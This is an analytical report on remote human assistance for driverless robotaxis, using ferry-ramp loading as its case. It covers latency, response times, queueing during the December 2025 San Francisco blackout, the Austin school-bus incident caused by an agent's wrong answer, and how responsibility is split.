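Waymo and the senator's office disagree about how much distance affects latency. Waymo argues in its letter that physical distance matters much less than the route a message takes through the network, since its two US sites are more than 1,000 miles apart but have the same median latency. The senator's office replies that the overseas median is two-thirds higher, which undermines the argument. Some of Waymo's agents are 8,500 miles from the cars, according to Axios. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so this distance alone accounts for nearly 70 of the extra 100 ms. The senator's office is right that distance adds delay. But for a car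 standing at a ramp, working from overseas adds 0.2 seconds to the round trip, and the agent's knowledge of local rules and gestures probably matters much more.

Waymo's "a matter of seconds" is more useful to a ferry operator than any of these latencies, but it is an average over very different tasks. Waymo's agents suggest paths around obstacles, and they also check whether a passenger has left the car or whether the seats are clean. If nine answers out of ten took 5 seconds and the tenth took a minute, the average would be 10.5 seconds, which the company could still fairly call a matter of seconds. Requests to interpret a deckhand's gestures might well be among the slow ones.

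The companies could publish better figures. Waymo assesses its agents partly on handling time, and Motional on the time they take to connect and to resolve a request. A ferry operator could learn most of what it needs to know from the median and 99th-percentile times for each type of scene.

### Latency when a person drives remotely

Latency matters far more when a remote person is steering than when an agent is choosing a lane for a stationary car. The remote driver sees a delayed picture, and each command reaches the car late. Motional's two figures give a combined delay of 380 ms, though they are only an illustration here because Motional does not allow remote driving. In that time, a car travels about 0.3 metres at 2 mph, 1.7 metres at 10 mph and 5.1 metres at 30 mph. The driver's reaction time adds to these distances.

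The delay also makes steering less accurate. A driver who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further. By the time the picture shows the turn, the car has turned too far, and the driver has to steer back. Driving slowly reduces the error because the car covers less ground before each correction takes effect.

The senator's office warns that a latency of only 300 ms can make remote driving dangerous. Its source is *Teleoperation* (Neumeier, Wintersberger and colleagues, 2019), which tested how latency affected the performance and perceived workload of 28 people driving several scenarios in a simulator. Latency worsened both their driving and their experience of it. This doesn't show how often they would crash on a real road, and 28 people are too few to fix an exact limit, so it is safer to treat 300 ms as a delay at which problems are likely than as a line between safe and dangerous.

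In 2025, Tener and colleagues still listed latency among the main difficulties of remote driving, though they did not test a threshold. For remote assistance, the senator's office found no research or federal standard that specifies how much latency is dangerous.

The 300 ms warning therefore applies most to Tesla, which lets a remote person drive but gave no latency. None of the companies whose latencies are public allows remote driving. Tesla's speed limits and connection check reduce the risk, but without the latency, outsiders can't work out how far one of its cars would travel after a deckhand signaled it to stop.

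Mobile network quality also varies from place to place, and a car's connection can get worse when its modem switches from one radio technology to another. A company can allow remote driving only where it has measured a good connection. That is difficult to do for a whole city, but a ferry terminal is small enough to measure properly. The company would have to repeat the measurements with a ship at the berth, because the steel hull may weaken the signal on the ramp.

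### How long people need to understand a scene

The four seconds allowed for understanding in the example may be too short. Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017), in *How Much Time Do Drivers Need to Obtain Situation Awareness?*, showed 34 people animated clips, 1 to 20 seconds long, of traffic on a three-lane road. After each clip, the participants placed the cars they remembered on a view from above and judged the cars' relative speeds. Their placement of the cars improved little beyond clips of 7 to 12 seconds, but their judgement of speed was still improving at 20 seconds.

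The researchers were interested in drivers in the seat, but the task resembles that of a remote agent, who also meets an unfamiliar scene on a screen. Speed hardly matters when all the surrounding cars are stationary or crawling, so the 7 to 12 seconds apply better to a ferry ramp than the 20. An agent who only has to choose between two lanes can also ignore most of the other vehicles. But the participants didn't have to interpret a gesture or work out which of two workers was in charge. If understanding took 10 seconds instead of 4, the response delay in the example would rise from 12 to 18 seconds.

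Far more experiments are about a person in the driver's seat who takes back control from the ADS, as in a Level 3 car. *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found a mean takeover time of about 2.7 seconds. People responded faster when the situation was more urgent, and more slowly when they were holding a phone or another device.

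That average is a poor guide to how long a person takes to step in when a car is stuck. Many of the experiments gave drivers only a few seconds before a simulated collision, but a person in a car stopped at a ramp has no collision to avoid. Timing also typically ends when the driver first brakes, steers or takes the wheel, which can happen before the driver understands the scene. The person at the ramp needs to know what the worker wants before doing anything.

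Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, tested 26 people on a simulated motorway, where the car asked them to take over although nothing dangerous was happening. They took between about 2 and 26 seconds. When they had been reading, they were slower and their times varied more. The lack of urgency makes this study a better match for ferry loading. The spread matters more to a ferry operator than the typical time, because one slow person holds up everybody behind.

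These participants were sitting in the driver's seat and expected requests. A commuter who has dozed off in the holding lane could take longer than any of them, and one who has gone to buy coffee could take several minutes. Still, an attentive person in the seat should usually be faster than a remote agent, because they don't have to wait for a connection, may have heard what the ticket agent said, and can lower the window and ask the worker.

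### When somebody has to come to the car

Help takes longer when a person has to get into the car, even if that person is already nearby. After the shooting in Austin in March 2026, a bystander filmed the stuck Waymo for nearly two minutes. According to Axios, a police officer arrived about 30 seconds into the video and scanned a code on the side of the car with his phone to contact Waymo. About 30 seconds later, he was able to get in. He took nearly another minute to switch off the ADS and drive the car to a nearby garage, while staying in contact with the company. Waymo says the episode lasted less than three minutes.

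For a ferry, the most useful figure is the 90 seconds or so after the officer reached for his phone. Ferry workers, like the officer, are already at the scene, so they would need almost no time to reach the car. But they would still have to identify themselves, unlock the car and take it out of automated mode. The officer followed a procedure that Waymo teaches to emergency services, so a deckhand who had never seen it would probably need longer.

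Help took much longer during a grass fire beside Interstate 280 in California in August 2025. Libero's *I robotaxi Waymo si bloccano, intervengono le forze dell'ordine*, an Italian report on a TechCrunch investigation, places the fire near Redwood City. The highway patrol had ordered drivers to leave the highway by driving against the normal direction of traffic. A Waymo could not do this, and remote assistance did not get it out. The Verge Today's *In a pinch, Waymo relies on cops and firefighters* (2026) quotes a Waymo employee saying on the emergency call that "unfortunately our car is not able to turn around". The employee asked for officers to drive the car away and find transport for the passenger.

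A highway patrol officer reportedly moved the car about 30 minutes after the call, but Libero gives no times, so this figure is less certain than the timeline from Austin. The cause of the delay is clearer. The employee understood the situation well enough to describe it in one sentence, so a faster network or a quicker agent would not have helped. The car could not make the required movement, and Waymo had to find someone who could. The same could happen at a terminal where the crew directs a car to reverse aboard or drive against a painted arrow.

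Waymo has its own roadside team for such cases. On a 2024 help page, Waymo told passengers that it monitored all its active cars and that the team would reach a stopped car "within a few minutes". This may be true in a city centre where the team has vehicles nearby, but it would be hard to achieve at a ferry terminal an hour's drive away, or on an island where the team would have to take the next ferry.

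Some waits in cities have apparently been much longer too. Wilson's *The Light Turns Green And The Waymos Won't Move* describes a woman stuck behind two Waymos at a traffic light who sat through ten green lights before she called the emergency number. At one to two minutes per cycle, that is 10 to 20 minutes. The headline gives 50 minutes for the whole wait, but her recording lasts 91 seconds, so the 50 minutes rest on her account. In December 2025, a Waymo drove past flares into a Hollywood street that firefighters had closed. Witnesses told KABC (*Waymo car drives into active fire scene in Hollywood*, 2025) that it stayed there for about ten minutes, then made a U-turn and left. It isn't clear whether a human helped, so the ten minutes measure how long the car was in the way, not how quickly anyone responded.

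These cases reached the news because something went wrong. A car that gets an answer after eight seconds rarely makes the news, so the cases show how long a wait can be, but not how often long waits happen. Still, public officials regard them as more than isolated mishaps. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) reports that the head of NHTSA wrote in a letter of "a clear pattern" of automated vehicles interfering with police, firefighters and paramedics. According to Futurism, the head of San Francisco's emergency management department testified that its public safety officers were having to move the cars themselves.

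In *Driverless AV Safety and First Responders* (2023), a presentation on stuck vehicles from when Cruise was still operating, City & County of San Francisco officials concluded that eye contact, simple gestures and conversation on the spot were "much faster than AV substitutes". A firefighter who wants a human driver to back up can wave and shout. With a driverless car, the same request may have to go through a call to the company and a remote adviser before the car moves. The comparison is three years old, and a car that can interpret a wave no longer needs that chain of people, but the problem remains for cars that can't.

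The number of companies adds to the delay. Police officials told PERF, a research organisation for American police leaders, that the companies have different vehicles and operating procedures. A deckhand might see a Waymo, a Zoox and a Tesla on the same sailing and would have to remember how to contact each company and get each car moving.

### What the wait costs at the ramp

If a ferry lane loads one car every *s* seconds, a delay of *T* seconds means *T* ÷ *s* fewer cars board in that time. We assume *s* is 6 seconds.

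| Help for the stuck car | Delay | Places lost |
|---|---|---|
| An agent who is already watching answers | 4 s | Fewer than 1 |
| An agent answers a new request | 12 s | 2 |
| A crew member gets in, as fast as the Austin officer | 90 s | 15 |
| An agent or crew member is slow to respond | 3 min | 30 |
| Someone has to travel to the terminal | 30 min | 300 |

The assumed rate affects the numbers but not their ranking. At one car every 4 seconds, a 12-second answer means losing three places and a 3-minute wait means losing 45. At one car every 10 seconds, the losses are about one place and 18. Any terminal could replace the assumed rate with its own by timing a few sailings.

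A car can lose its place without making the ship late. Suppose the crew has 15 minutes to load 120 cars, which takes 12 minutes if nothing goes wrong. The three spare minutes are enough for one 3-minute wait or fifteen 12-second waits. The short waits only become a problem when many automated cars are on the same sailing. If 30 of the 120 cars each had to wait 12 seconds for an answer, one after another, loading would take six minutes longer and the ship would leave three minutes late. With a half-hour wait, the crew would have to clear the ramp another way or cancel the sailing.

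Where the car stops matters as much as how long it stays there. A 3-minute wait in a holding lane may barely delay loading, because the crew can load the other lanes first, but nobody can get past a car stopped on a single ramp.

Knowing how long the wait will be would also help the crew. Tener and colleagues suggest that a remote operator could type a message about the problem and the expected time to solve it, which the car would display to people nearby. A ferry worker who reads "about 10 seconds" can wait, while one who reads "5 minutes" can send the other lanes aboard first, if there is room, or start the procedure for moving the car by hand.

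The cheapest way to shorten the wait may be for the car to contact an agent earlier, while it is still in the holding lane and before the crew starts loading. The agent would then have time to look around, find out who is directing traffic and check which lane the car is in. When the worker waves, the agent would only have to interpret that gesture and answer, which might take about four seconds. Keeping an agent connected for ten minutes at $30 an hour would add $5 per loading, doubling the $5 assumed earlier for a call, but it would save the ferry most of the delay.

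### No signal on the deck

Inside the hull, the wait for a human may have no upper limit, because without a connection it lasts until somebody on board acts or the signal returns. Stanford CIS, an internet law centre, speculated that Waymo's cars in a city would likewise have been unable to receive any remote help if a local power cut had taken down all wireless communications.

If the connection is lost, Waymo's cars can continue to a suitable place and pull over, Motional's and Zoox's can reach a safe position by themselves, and Nuro's automatically come to a safe state. These responses are sensible on an open road, but a car on a vehicle deck is already parked and has nowhere to pull over, so it stands still while the cars behind it wait to go ashore.

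The procedure from Austin could fail there as well. The officer phoned Waymo and stayed in contact while he took the car out of automated mode. Inside the hull, a deckhand's phone may have no better signal than the car, so losing the network could prevent both remote help and a local takeover. A crew member could walk to an open deck to call, but this would add several minutes, and the caller could no longer see the car. Any procedure for releasing the car would therefore have to work offline.

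When the signal is weak but not absent, remote assistance can cope better than remote driving. Suppose the car can send only 0.2 megabits per second. Live video at 3 megabits per second would be impossible, so nobody could drive the car remotely. A 0.2-megabyte photograph would take 8 seconds to send, and a remote agent could use it to judge whether an object on the deck is an empty bag. A five-second clip of a deckhand's gesture, compressed to one megabyte, would take 40 seconds. By then the deckhand would probably have repeated the gesture or given up, but the agent could still tell the car which lane to follow off the ship.

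It would be better to settle as much as possible before boarding. While the car still has a connection, an agent could confirm the unloading rule for that route, for example that the driver must wait for the crew's signal before moving. The car would then only have to recognise the signal, which is easier than working out the whole procedure. It would also need a time limit for trying to connect. After ten seconds without success, it could display a stored message telling the crew that it has no connection and how to release it. Two places would be lost in those ten seconds at the assumed rate, but the crew could then start moving the car by hand instead of waiting for a reply that may not come.

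## What happens when many vehicles ask for help at once

In the twelve-second example at the ferry ramp, the car waited one second for a free agent. A wait that short is realistic only when few other cars are requesting help. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led many Waymo cars to send similar requests within a few hours, and some stood at dark traffic lights until an agent responded.

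### Why a few agents can serve a large fleet

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty worldwide for 3,000 vehicles, or roughly 43 vehicles per agent. The fleet has since grown to more than 3,800, according to Jalopnik's *Puke And Poop Are Just Part Of The Nightmare*. With the same number of agents on duty, that would be about 54 vehicles per agent. Waymo's figure of 70 counts the agents on duty at one time, though the article treats it as everyone the company employs for this work.

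One agent for every 43 cars is more workable than it sounds. If each answer takes 30 seconds, a figure invented for illustration, one agent can give 120 answers an hour. The agents could then keep up until each car asked for help almost three times an hour, or about once every 21 minutes.

Sharing the agents also shortens the wait. Suppose ten agents each look after their own group of cars and are busy 80% of the time. If requests arrive at random, a car waits two minutes on average, because one agent can have a queue while another has nothing to do. If the same ten agents serve all the cars together, the average wait falls to about six seconds.

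A company can use the average number of requests to decide how many agents it needs when the requests are independent. For example, a delivery van that blocks a car in Phoenix doesn't make a car in Austin more likely to need help. But a power cut affects many cars at once, and the average is then unreliable for deciding how many agents to have.

Suppose a company has 8 requests in progress on average, and enough agents for all of them. If the requests arrive independently, the standard deviation is the square root of 8, or about 3, so the number will rarely go above 14. If they arrive in batches of *n*, the variance is (*n* + 1)/2 times as large. With batches of 20, the standard deviation is about 9, so the company will quite often have more than 14 requests in progress, even though its average workload is the same.

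Daw, Hampshire and Pender (2019), in *Beyond Safety Drivers*, worked out how to staff a remote centre that receives requests for help in large batches. They concluded that such a centre needs far fewer people than a fleet with a safety driver in every car. In their model, each batch comes from a single car, which simulates several things that might happen next and sends each one to a different person. The mathematics also applies to batches from many cars, but their conclusion about staffing does not cover all of a city's cars asking for help at once.

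### A queue that outlasts its cause

In an example with invented numbers, a company has 10 agents who each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 20 requests a minute. On an ordinary day, 16 requests arrive each minute. The Erlang C formula, which call centres use to plan staffing, gives a 41% chance that a car has to wait and a mean wait of about 6 seconds across all requests.

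Then the lights go out in part of the city, and for half an hour 32 requests arrive each minute. The queue grows by 12 a minute. After that, the rate returns to 16, and the agents can shorten the queue by only 4 a minute.

| Time since the surge began | Requests waiting | Wait for a new request |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 60 | 3 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 180 | 9 minutes |
| 30 minutes, when the surge ends | 360 | 18 minutes |
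| 75 minutes | 180 | 9 minutes |
| 120 minutes | Back to normal | About 6 seconds |

Demand only doubled, but the longest wait went from seconds to 18 minutes, and the queue lasted 90 minutes longer than the surge.

The Erlang C formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that the time per request varies randomly around 30 seconds, and that any agent can answer any request. The surge calculation ignores the random variation, which hardly matters once the queue is long. Both assume that agents answer in order of arrival, that no car gives up or asks twice, and that no request resolves itself.

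The assumption that no car resolves its own request makes a big difference. If a waiting car resolved its own request after five minutes on average, the queue would level off at about 60 requests, and a car that still needed an agent would wait a little over two minutes. This may be closer to an ordinary day at Waymo, where the ADS resolves most requests before an agent answers. But at a dark traffic light, Waymo's cars wait for the agent.

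Repeated requests, by contrast, add to the agents' work. After a long wait the scene has often changed, so the agent's answer may no longer apply, and the car then has to ask again. If that happened with one answer in five, the ordinary 16 requests a minute would become 20, which is all the agents can handle. The queue from the surge would then never clear, even with the lights back on.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, Smith suspected that something similar had made the San Francisco delays worse. He wrote that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can create "spiraling delays" beyond what a shortage of agents would cause. He also noticed that some of the robotaxis were blocking each other. If one stuck car is behind another and the rear car's request is first in the queue, the agent spends 30 seconds on a car that still cannot move. Helping the front car first would be better, but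 the software can arrange this only if it treats the cars as a group.

### The evening of 20 December 2025

The most detailed account of what the cars did during the blackout is Waymo's (2026) filing to the California Public Utilities Commission, which issues permits for robotaxi passenger services. A substation fire had cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area for at least part of that time.

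Some traffic lights were dark by noon, but according to the filing, the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. Waymo's software treats a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and only sometimes sends an agent a request to confirm that the car may go. At about 3 PM, the company began calling cars back because some of its own facilities had lost power.

At about 5 PM the number of requests rose well above normal. Agents took longer to answer, and some cars stood at dark junctions waiting for a reply. Waymo suspended its ride service at about 5:55 PM and resumed it the next day, except where the power was still out.

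Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), a blog post published three days after the blackout, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its service was new, and they had worked in smaller outages. So the cars already had a rule for dark junctions and were asking agents only whether to apply it. Each request was sensible for one car, but together they overloaded the agents.

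The problem continued after the service ended, because the cars still had to leave the streets, many through the same dark junctions. Sam Cooper, who manages incident response at Waymo, later told a city hearing that the company had not immediately cancelled trips in progress because it wanted passengers to reach their destinations, The Voice of San Francisco reported. Waymo had also relied on the power company's estimates of when the electricity would return, which proved too optimistic.

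### What 1,593 stops measure

Waymo's filing reports 1,593 stops of 120 seconds or more in the affected area. Over 96% ended when the vehicle drove on by itself. Somebody had to retrieve the vehicle in the remaining cases, about 60.

The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) calls these stoppage events. A stoppage event occurs when a vehicle stops, cannot proceed without outside assistance, and stays stopped for at least 30 seconds for fleet-wide statistics or two minutes for reports on individual stops. Outside assistance can range from a remote agent's advice to a firefighter driving the car away. Waiting at a red light or giving way to another road user does not count by itself.

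A stoppage event starts when the car stops, however, even if it stopped for a routine reason. If a car is stopped for 100 seconds in a traffic jam and then needs an agent's help for 25 seconds, the event lasts 125 seconds, although the need for help added only 25. Under this definition, a car stopped at the kerb also counts as much as one stopped in the middle of a junction.

Waymo adds that its total may include stops caused by congestion, erratic drivers or a stationary vehicle ahead, and that only an expert review of each event could show whether the help was necessary. If the total includes cars that were waiting in traffic, it covers more than the Commission's definition does. But it leaves out a car that blocked a junction for 110 seconds.

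The figure of more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis in the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* counts stops, not cars. Only 829 robotaxis were in the area, so each made about two such stops on average, and some may have made none.

Better figures should exist, because the Commission's form for individual stops records whether the car blocked a traffic lane, a junction, a bus or an emergency vehicle, and how long it stood there. The form covers only stops during passenger service. Waymo treats these reports as confidential, and at the hearing in March 2026 its representatives declined to say how long the cars had obstructed traffic.

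### What the city saw

*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments, lists 42 incidents with automated vehicles between 2 PM and midnight. There had been six the Saturday before. A quarter of the reports mention more than one automated vehicle, and the busiest period was from 6 to 8 PM, after Waymo had suspended its service. Stopped Waymos blocked public transport in seven cases and delayed one public transport vehicle by 41 minutes. The city's records probably miss many cases, because the people who made them were busy with the emergency.

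In the worst documented delay, a disabled Waymo stopped an ambulance on its way, and the ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. Dispatchers had sent it out at 5:14 PM. Staff called Waymo's hotline for emergency services at 5:28 and again at 5:55 to ask when a field team would come.

Meanwhile, another Waymo was blocking a fire engine on its way to a fire near Grant Avenue. A dispatcher called the hotline at 5:43 and was still on hold ten minutes later. Mass Transit's *Inside Daniel Lurie's handling of Waymo crisis during S.F. power outages* shows that the mayor texted the company himself about this car at 5:46, the first of five such messages in three hours.

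Between about 3 and 8 PM, dispatchers made 31 calls to the hotline, spending 2 hours and 36 minutes on them. One staff member was on the line for 53 minutes. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports this as 53 minutes on hold, and the head of the emergency department said the same at the hearing. But the city's written account says the person was on hold for most of that time.

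The 53 minutes was time city staff spent waiting to speak to someone at Waymo, not time a car spent waiting for an agent. The two queues are connected, because dispatchers have to call more often when more cars are stopped in junctions, and Waymo counts the team that deals with emergency services among its 70 agents. The company told the hearing that the surge in requests had also slowed the hotline. The surge cannot be the only reason for slow responses, because dispatchers had already spent 38 minutes on five calls one afternoon in June 2025 without getting an effective response.

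A third queue formed for the cars that had to be retrieved in person. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo's Driverless Robotaxis Still Need A Lot Of Human Assistance*, which draws on Washington Post reporting, towing companies received a flurry of requests during the blackout. One operator said his crews can spend ten minutes to an hour looking for a car because Waymo doesn't give them its exact location. Police and firefighters moved some of the cars themselves. Waymo knew of two such cases, while the city recorded at least four.

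### One answer for the whole fleet

In the invented example, the company would need more than 16 agents to keep up with the surge, and 20 would cut the average wait to about 2 seconds. But staffing the ten extra positions around the clock at $30 an hour would cost $2.6 million a year, and those agents would have little to do on most days. Trained staff on call would cost less, but they would need to be able to start within minutes. In a Reuters report republished by the Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that the government should make sure companies have backup remote staff for catastrophic failures. She and Koopman both want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size.

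Waymo chose to reduce the number of requests for help. Its filing describes an internal alert that goes off when requests about dark traffic lights suddenly increase, and a way to mark a region as blacked out. The blackout then explains a dark light, so cars in that region need fewer confirmations. Chinmay Jain, a product director at Waymo, said at the hearing that the cars "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance" in such cases (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*).

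This works because all the cars need the same answer. Suppose the extra 16 requests a minute in the example are all about dark lights, and the company marks the area five minutes into the surge. About 30 of the 60 requests in the queue then need no further answer. New requests fall back to 16 a minute, and the agents clear the other 30 in about eight minutes. Without the message, the queue would take two hours to clear. The alert matters as much as the message because each minute of delay adds 12 requests to the queue.

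A single answer sent to many cars can also be wrong for many of them at once. During the blackout, police officers were directing traffic at some of the dark junctions, where cars must follow the officer instead of treating the junction as a four-way stop. The region's label does not show which junctions have an officer. The November 2026 recall that Hogan describes showed that the whole fleet had trouble with junctions under manual control. A message to the fleet should therefore give the general rule, and each car should still check for people who override it.

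Some problems that many vehicles share can't be solved by sending a message. *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* (Popa, 2026) reports that Waymo cars in San Francisco ran out of charge and blocked traffic over the Fourth of July holiday in 2026. A car with an empty battery needs a truck or a charger, however clear its instructions are. On 18 November 2026, heavy rain flooded some of the city's streets, and several Waymos stopped in or near the water. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that the company paused its service there at around 11 AM. The pause is also a single instruction to the whole fleet, but it helps cars that have not yet reached the water more than those already in it.

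### Thirty automated cars on one sailing

A ferry could produce the same kind of surge on a small scale, though nobody has reported one. If the crew closes the usual ramp and waves a whole lane towards another, every automated car in that lane will need help with the same instruction within a few minutes. Cars with the same software are also likely to misinterpret the same gesture.

Suppose 30 of the 120 cars on a sailing belong to one company, which has two agents free. At 30 seconds a request, the agents can release four cars a minute, but the crew could load ten. The 30 cars take seven and a half minutes to board instead of three. If loading had three minutes to spare, the ship leaves a minute and a half late. Five agents could keep up with the crew, but the company would need them only while the lane was boarding.

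The agents should also answer requests in lane order, because the tenth car can't move while the first is still waiting for help. The robotaxis that blocked each other in San Francisco had the same problem.

One instruction, such as "this lane boards by the left-hand ramp today", could serve all 30 cars. An agent could confirm it with the crew once, and the company could send it to all its cars in the lane. The same goes for the rule about headlights, the ban on stopping on the apron, and whether a driver may start the engine before the crew signals. If the cars come from several companies, the ferry operator would have to send the message in a format they all accept. It should go out before boarding, while the cars still have a connection.

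A shared message cannot replace the signals meant for a single car, such as a deckhand's raised palm to stop it half a metre from the bumper in front. The message also should not set the cars moving, because if it named the wrong ramp, all 30 cars could head there at once. Each car should wait until the one ahead has moved and the deckhand has signalled, so that the crew can notice the mistake with the first car and stop the rest.

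Until such messages exist, a ferry operator could limit the number of automated cars on each sailing. With two agents, each automated car in the example takes 15 seconds to board instead of 6, so the three spare minutes would cover the extra time for 20 cars.

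## Human mistakes, responsibility and what the law requires

Adding agents or sending one message to the whole fleet would shorten the wait for an answer, but neither helps if the answer is wrong. Calling a human makes sense only if that person usually understands the scene better than the software. In January 2026 in Austin, Texas, a driverless car stopped correctly for a school bus, then drove past it after a person gave it a wrong answer.

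### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives preliminary findings from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States. At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January, a school bus had stopped on East Oltorf Street to pick up students. It was flashing its red lights and had extended its two stop arms, the folding stop signs on its side. The street has two lanes in each direction with no barrier between opposing traffic, and the morning was clear and dry.

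An empty Waymo coming from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car passed the bus on the Waymo's side of the road. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo and the car behind it then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. In all, six vehicles passed the bus without a crash.

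The other five vehicles presumably had human drivers, so most of the people involved made worse decisions than the software did at first. The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026) reports that the passing cars prompted the Waymo's question, but NTSB gives only the order of events. If the newspaper is right, drivers who broke the law lowered the software's confidence in a correct decision, and an agent's mistake then reversed it.

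The NTSB has not determined the cause. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The senator's office wondered whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated information. That seems unlikely, because the stop arms were still out when the Waymo passed, and a delay of a fraction of a second would hardly have changed what the agent saw. The agent may have misjudged the image, looked at another vehicle or chosen the wrong button, but these are guesses.

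The agent's mistake doesn't explain the wider pattern either. Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymos that school year before the recall in December, and Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reports another on 25 March. The January incident is unusual because the exact question and answer are public.

### Why the check did not catch it

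All seven companies told Senator Markey in letters that their cars would not follow dangerous advice. Motional gave an object in the planned path as an example of what its cars check for. Waymo wrote that its automated driving system rejects unsafe path suggestions and that the company tests this in every software release.

The agent in Austin answered a question of fact rather than suggesting a path, and the ADS then planned its own way forward. The bus was stopped on the other side of the road, so the Waymo's lane was probably clear, and a collision check would have detected no problem.

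The law requires drivers to stop because children may step out, even if nobody is in the road yet. An ADS could also check whether a manoeuvre is legal, but the check would depend on whether the signals were active, which the agent had got wrong. Once the ADS accepted the agent's "No", such a check would have classed driving on as legal.

A similar mistake had already happened in January 2024, when, according to Koopman, a Waymo ran a red light on an incorrect command from a remote operator. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, presumably in reaction to the car. No injuries were reported. A car can therefore endanger people without touching them, because those with the right of way react when it fails to stop.

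An ADS could give an agent's answer some weight without treating it as certain. Suppose, with invented figures, that the ADS estimates from its cameras a 90% chance that a school bus's signals are active, and that agents answer such questions correctly 99% of the time. The odds that the signals are active start at 9 to 1. If the agent says they are off, the odds fall by a factor of 99, to 1 to 11. There is still a 1 in 12 chance that the signals are active, which is far too high for the car to drive past the bus.

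If a second agent independently answered "No", the chance would fall to about one in 1,090. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because two people looking at the same poor image may make the same mistake. But a second opinion would take only a few seconds, and the car would need one only when the answer contradicted what its cameras detected and would allow a risky movement.

A stricter check can also reject good advice. Smith speculated that the Waymos that stood still at dark junctions during the San Francisco blackout might have rejected everything the agents recommended. At a ferry, a car that refused every manoeuvre against a road marking would refuse a deckhand's lawful order to drive against a painted arrow.

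### If the agent misreads the deckhand

If an agent mistakes a deckhand's signal to the next lane for a signal to the stuck car, the stuck car and the car in that lane may start at the same time. Collision avoidance should stop them before they touch, but they may then block the ramp.

A worse mistake would be to miss an order to wait on shore when the crew is about to move the ramp. The check finds no obstacle because nothing is in the way yet, so the car may end up on the apron just before the ferry leaves, and its low speed would not help much there.

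The deckhand knows what the signal meant and so can correct the agent. Before moving, the car could show "left lane" on an outside display and wait two seconds. If the deckhand raises a palm, the car stays where it is. With 30 automated cars on a sailing, the pauses would add one minute, which fits within the three spare minutes in the earlier example. The car should pause only before it moves. It should obey a "stop" from the agent or the deckhand at once, unless it is on the apron.

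This works only if the ADS recognises a raised palm and the deckhand has time to read the display. It would not have helped in Austin, where nobody was standing by to correct the agent.

### How often agents are wrong

Senator Markey asked the companies to describe every crash or near miss in which remote assistance played a part. Only Motional replied that it had none. Waymo withheld the information as confidential, but said it does not redact the descriptions in its collision reports to the federal regulator. Those reports could reveal an agent's mistake that led to a crash, but not one like the mistake in Austin, where the vehicle hit nothing.

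The companies did describe how they try to prevent mistakes. Motional trains its agents for about 60 days. Waymo retests its agents every six months, and if an agent makes a mistake, it immediately suspends the agent's certificate until they complete more training. May Mobility turns badly handled requests into simulations for practice.

May Mobility's agents work just under seven hours per shift and take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes, while Aurora's work 12-hour shifts with breaks. May Mobility's shuttles and Aurora's trucks may send very different numbers of requests, so the hours alone don't show which agents are more tired.

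Waymo judges its agents on both correctness and handling time. These can conflict at a ferry, where an agent may need to watch the deckhand repeat a gesture before answering. An agent who answers after three seconds does well on handling time but may cause the car to board from the wrong lane. A company whose cars use ferries should therefore judge agents on the outcome of the loading and let them say "I can't tell" without a penalty.

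### Agents abroad and foreign licences

Waymo is the only one of the seven companies with agents abroad, and about half of its agents work in the Philippines. These agents must hold a valid Philippine driving licence, have a clean driving record and pass an English test. Waymo trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Only staff in the United States handle collisions and other complex events.

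The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one, because the rules differ, and that foreign law may apply to the centres instead of US data-protection requirements. The other companies require a US licence, although Motional exempts a few agents who cannot get one because of a physical disability. Waymo says it has several sites so that if one centre fails, another can take over its work at any hour.

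The agent who gave the wrong answer in Austin was in Michigan, so working from abroad did not cause that mistake. But one case doesn't show that overseas agents are as good as US ones. A US licence exam would at least test whether agents know when to stop for a school bus.

A licence requirement would not test whether an agent can understand a deckhand. The Philippines has many islands and car ferries, so an agent there may have boarded more ferries than an agent in Arizona. For ferry loading, the operator's own training matters more than which country issued the licence.

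Koopman also asks whether, after a serious crash, police could test an agent in another country for alcohol or a court could hold that agent to account. This objection applies however well overseas agents work. He recommends that states require remote staff to work in a specified jurisdiction, such as the state where the cars drive.

### Who is responsible for bad advice

All seven companies say the ADS is always the driver, except when Tesla's staff drive remotely. Nuro, for example, calls the ADS the only driver and operator whenever the car is in driverless mode.

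They have reasons for this beyond avoiding blame. An agent who answers a question does not steer or brake, and the car should reach a safe state even if nobody answers. Waymo adds that its agents help for a few seconds and return to a common pool, unlike aircraft dispatchers, who follow a flight from beginning to end. Remote assistance therefore differs from remote driving, in which a person must control every movement.

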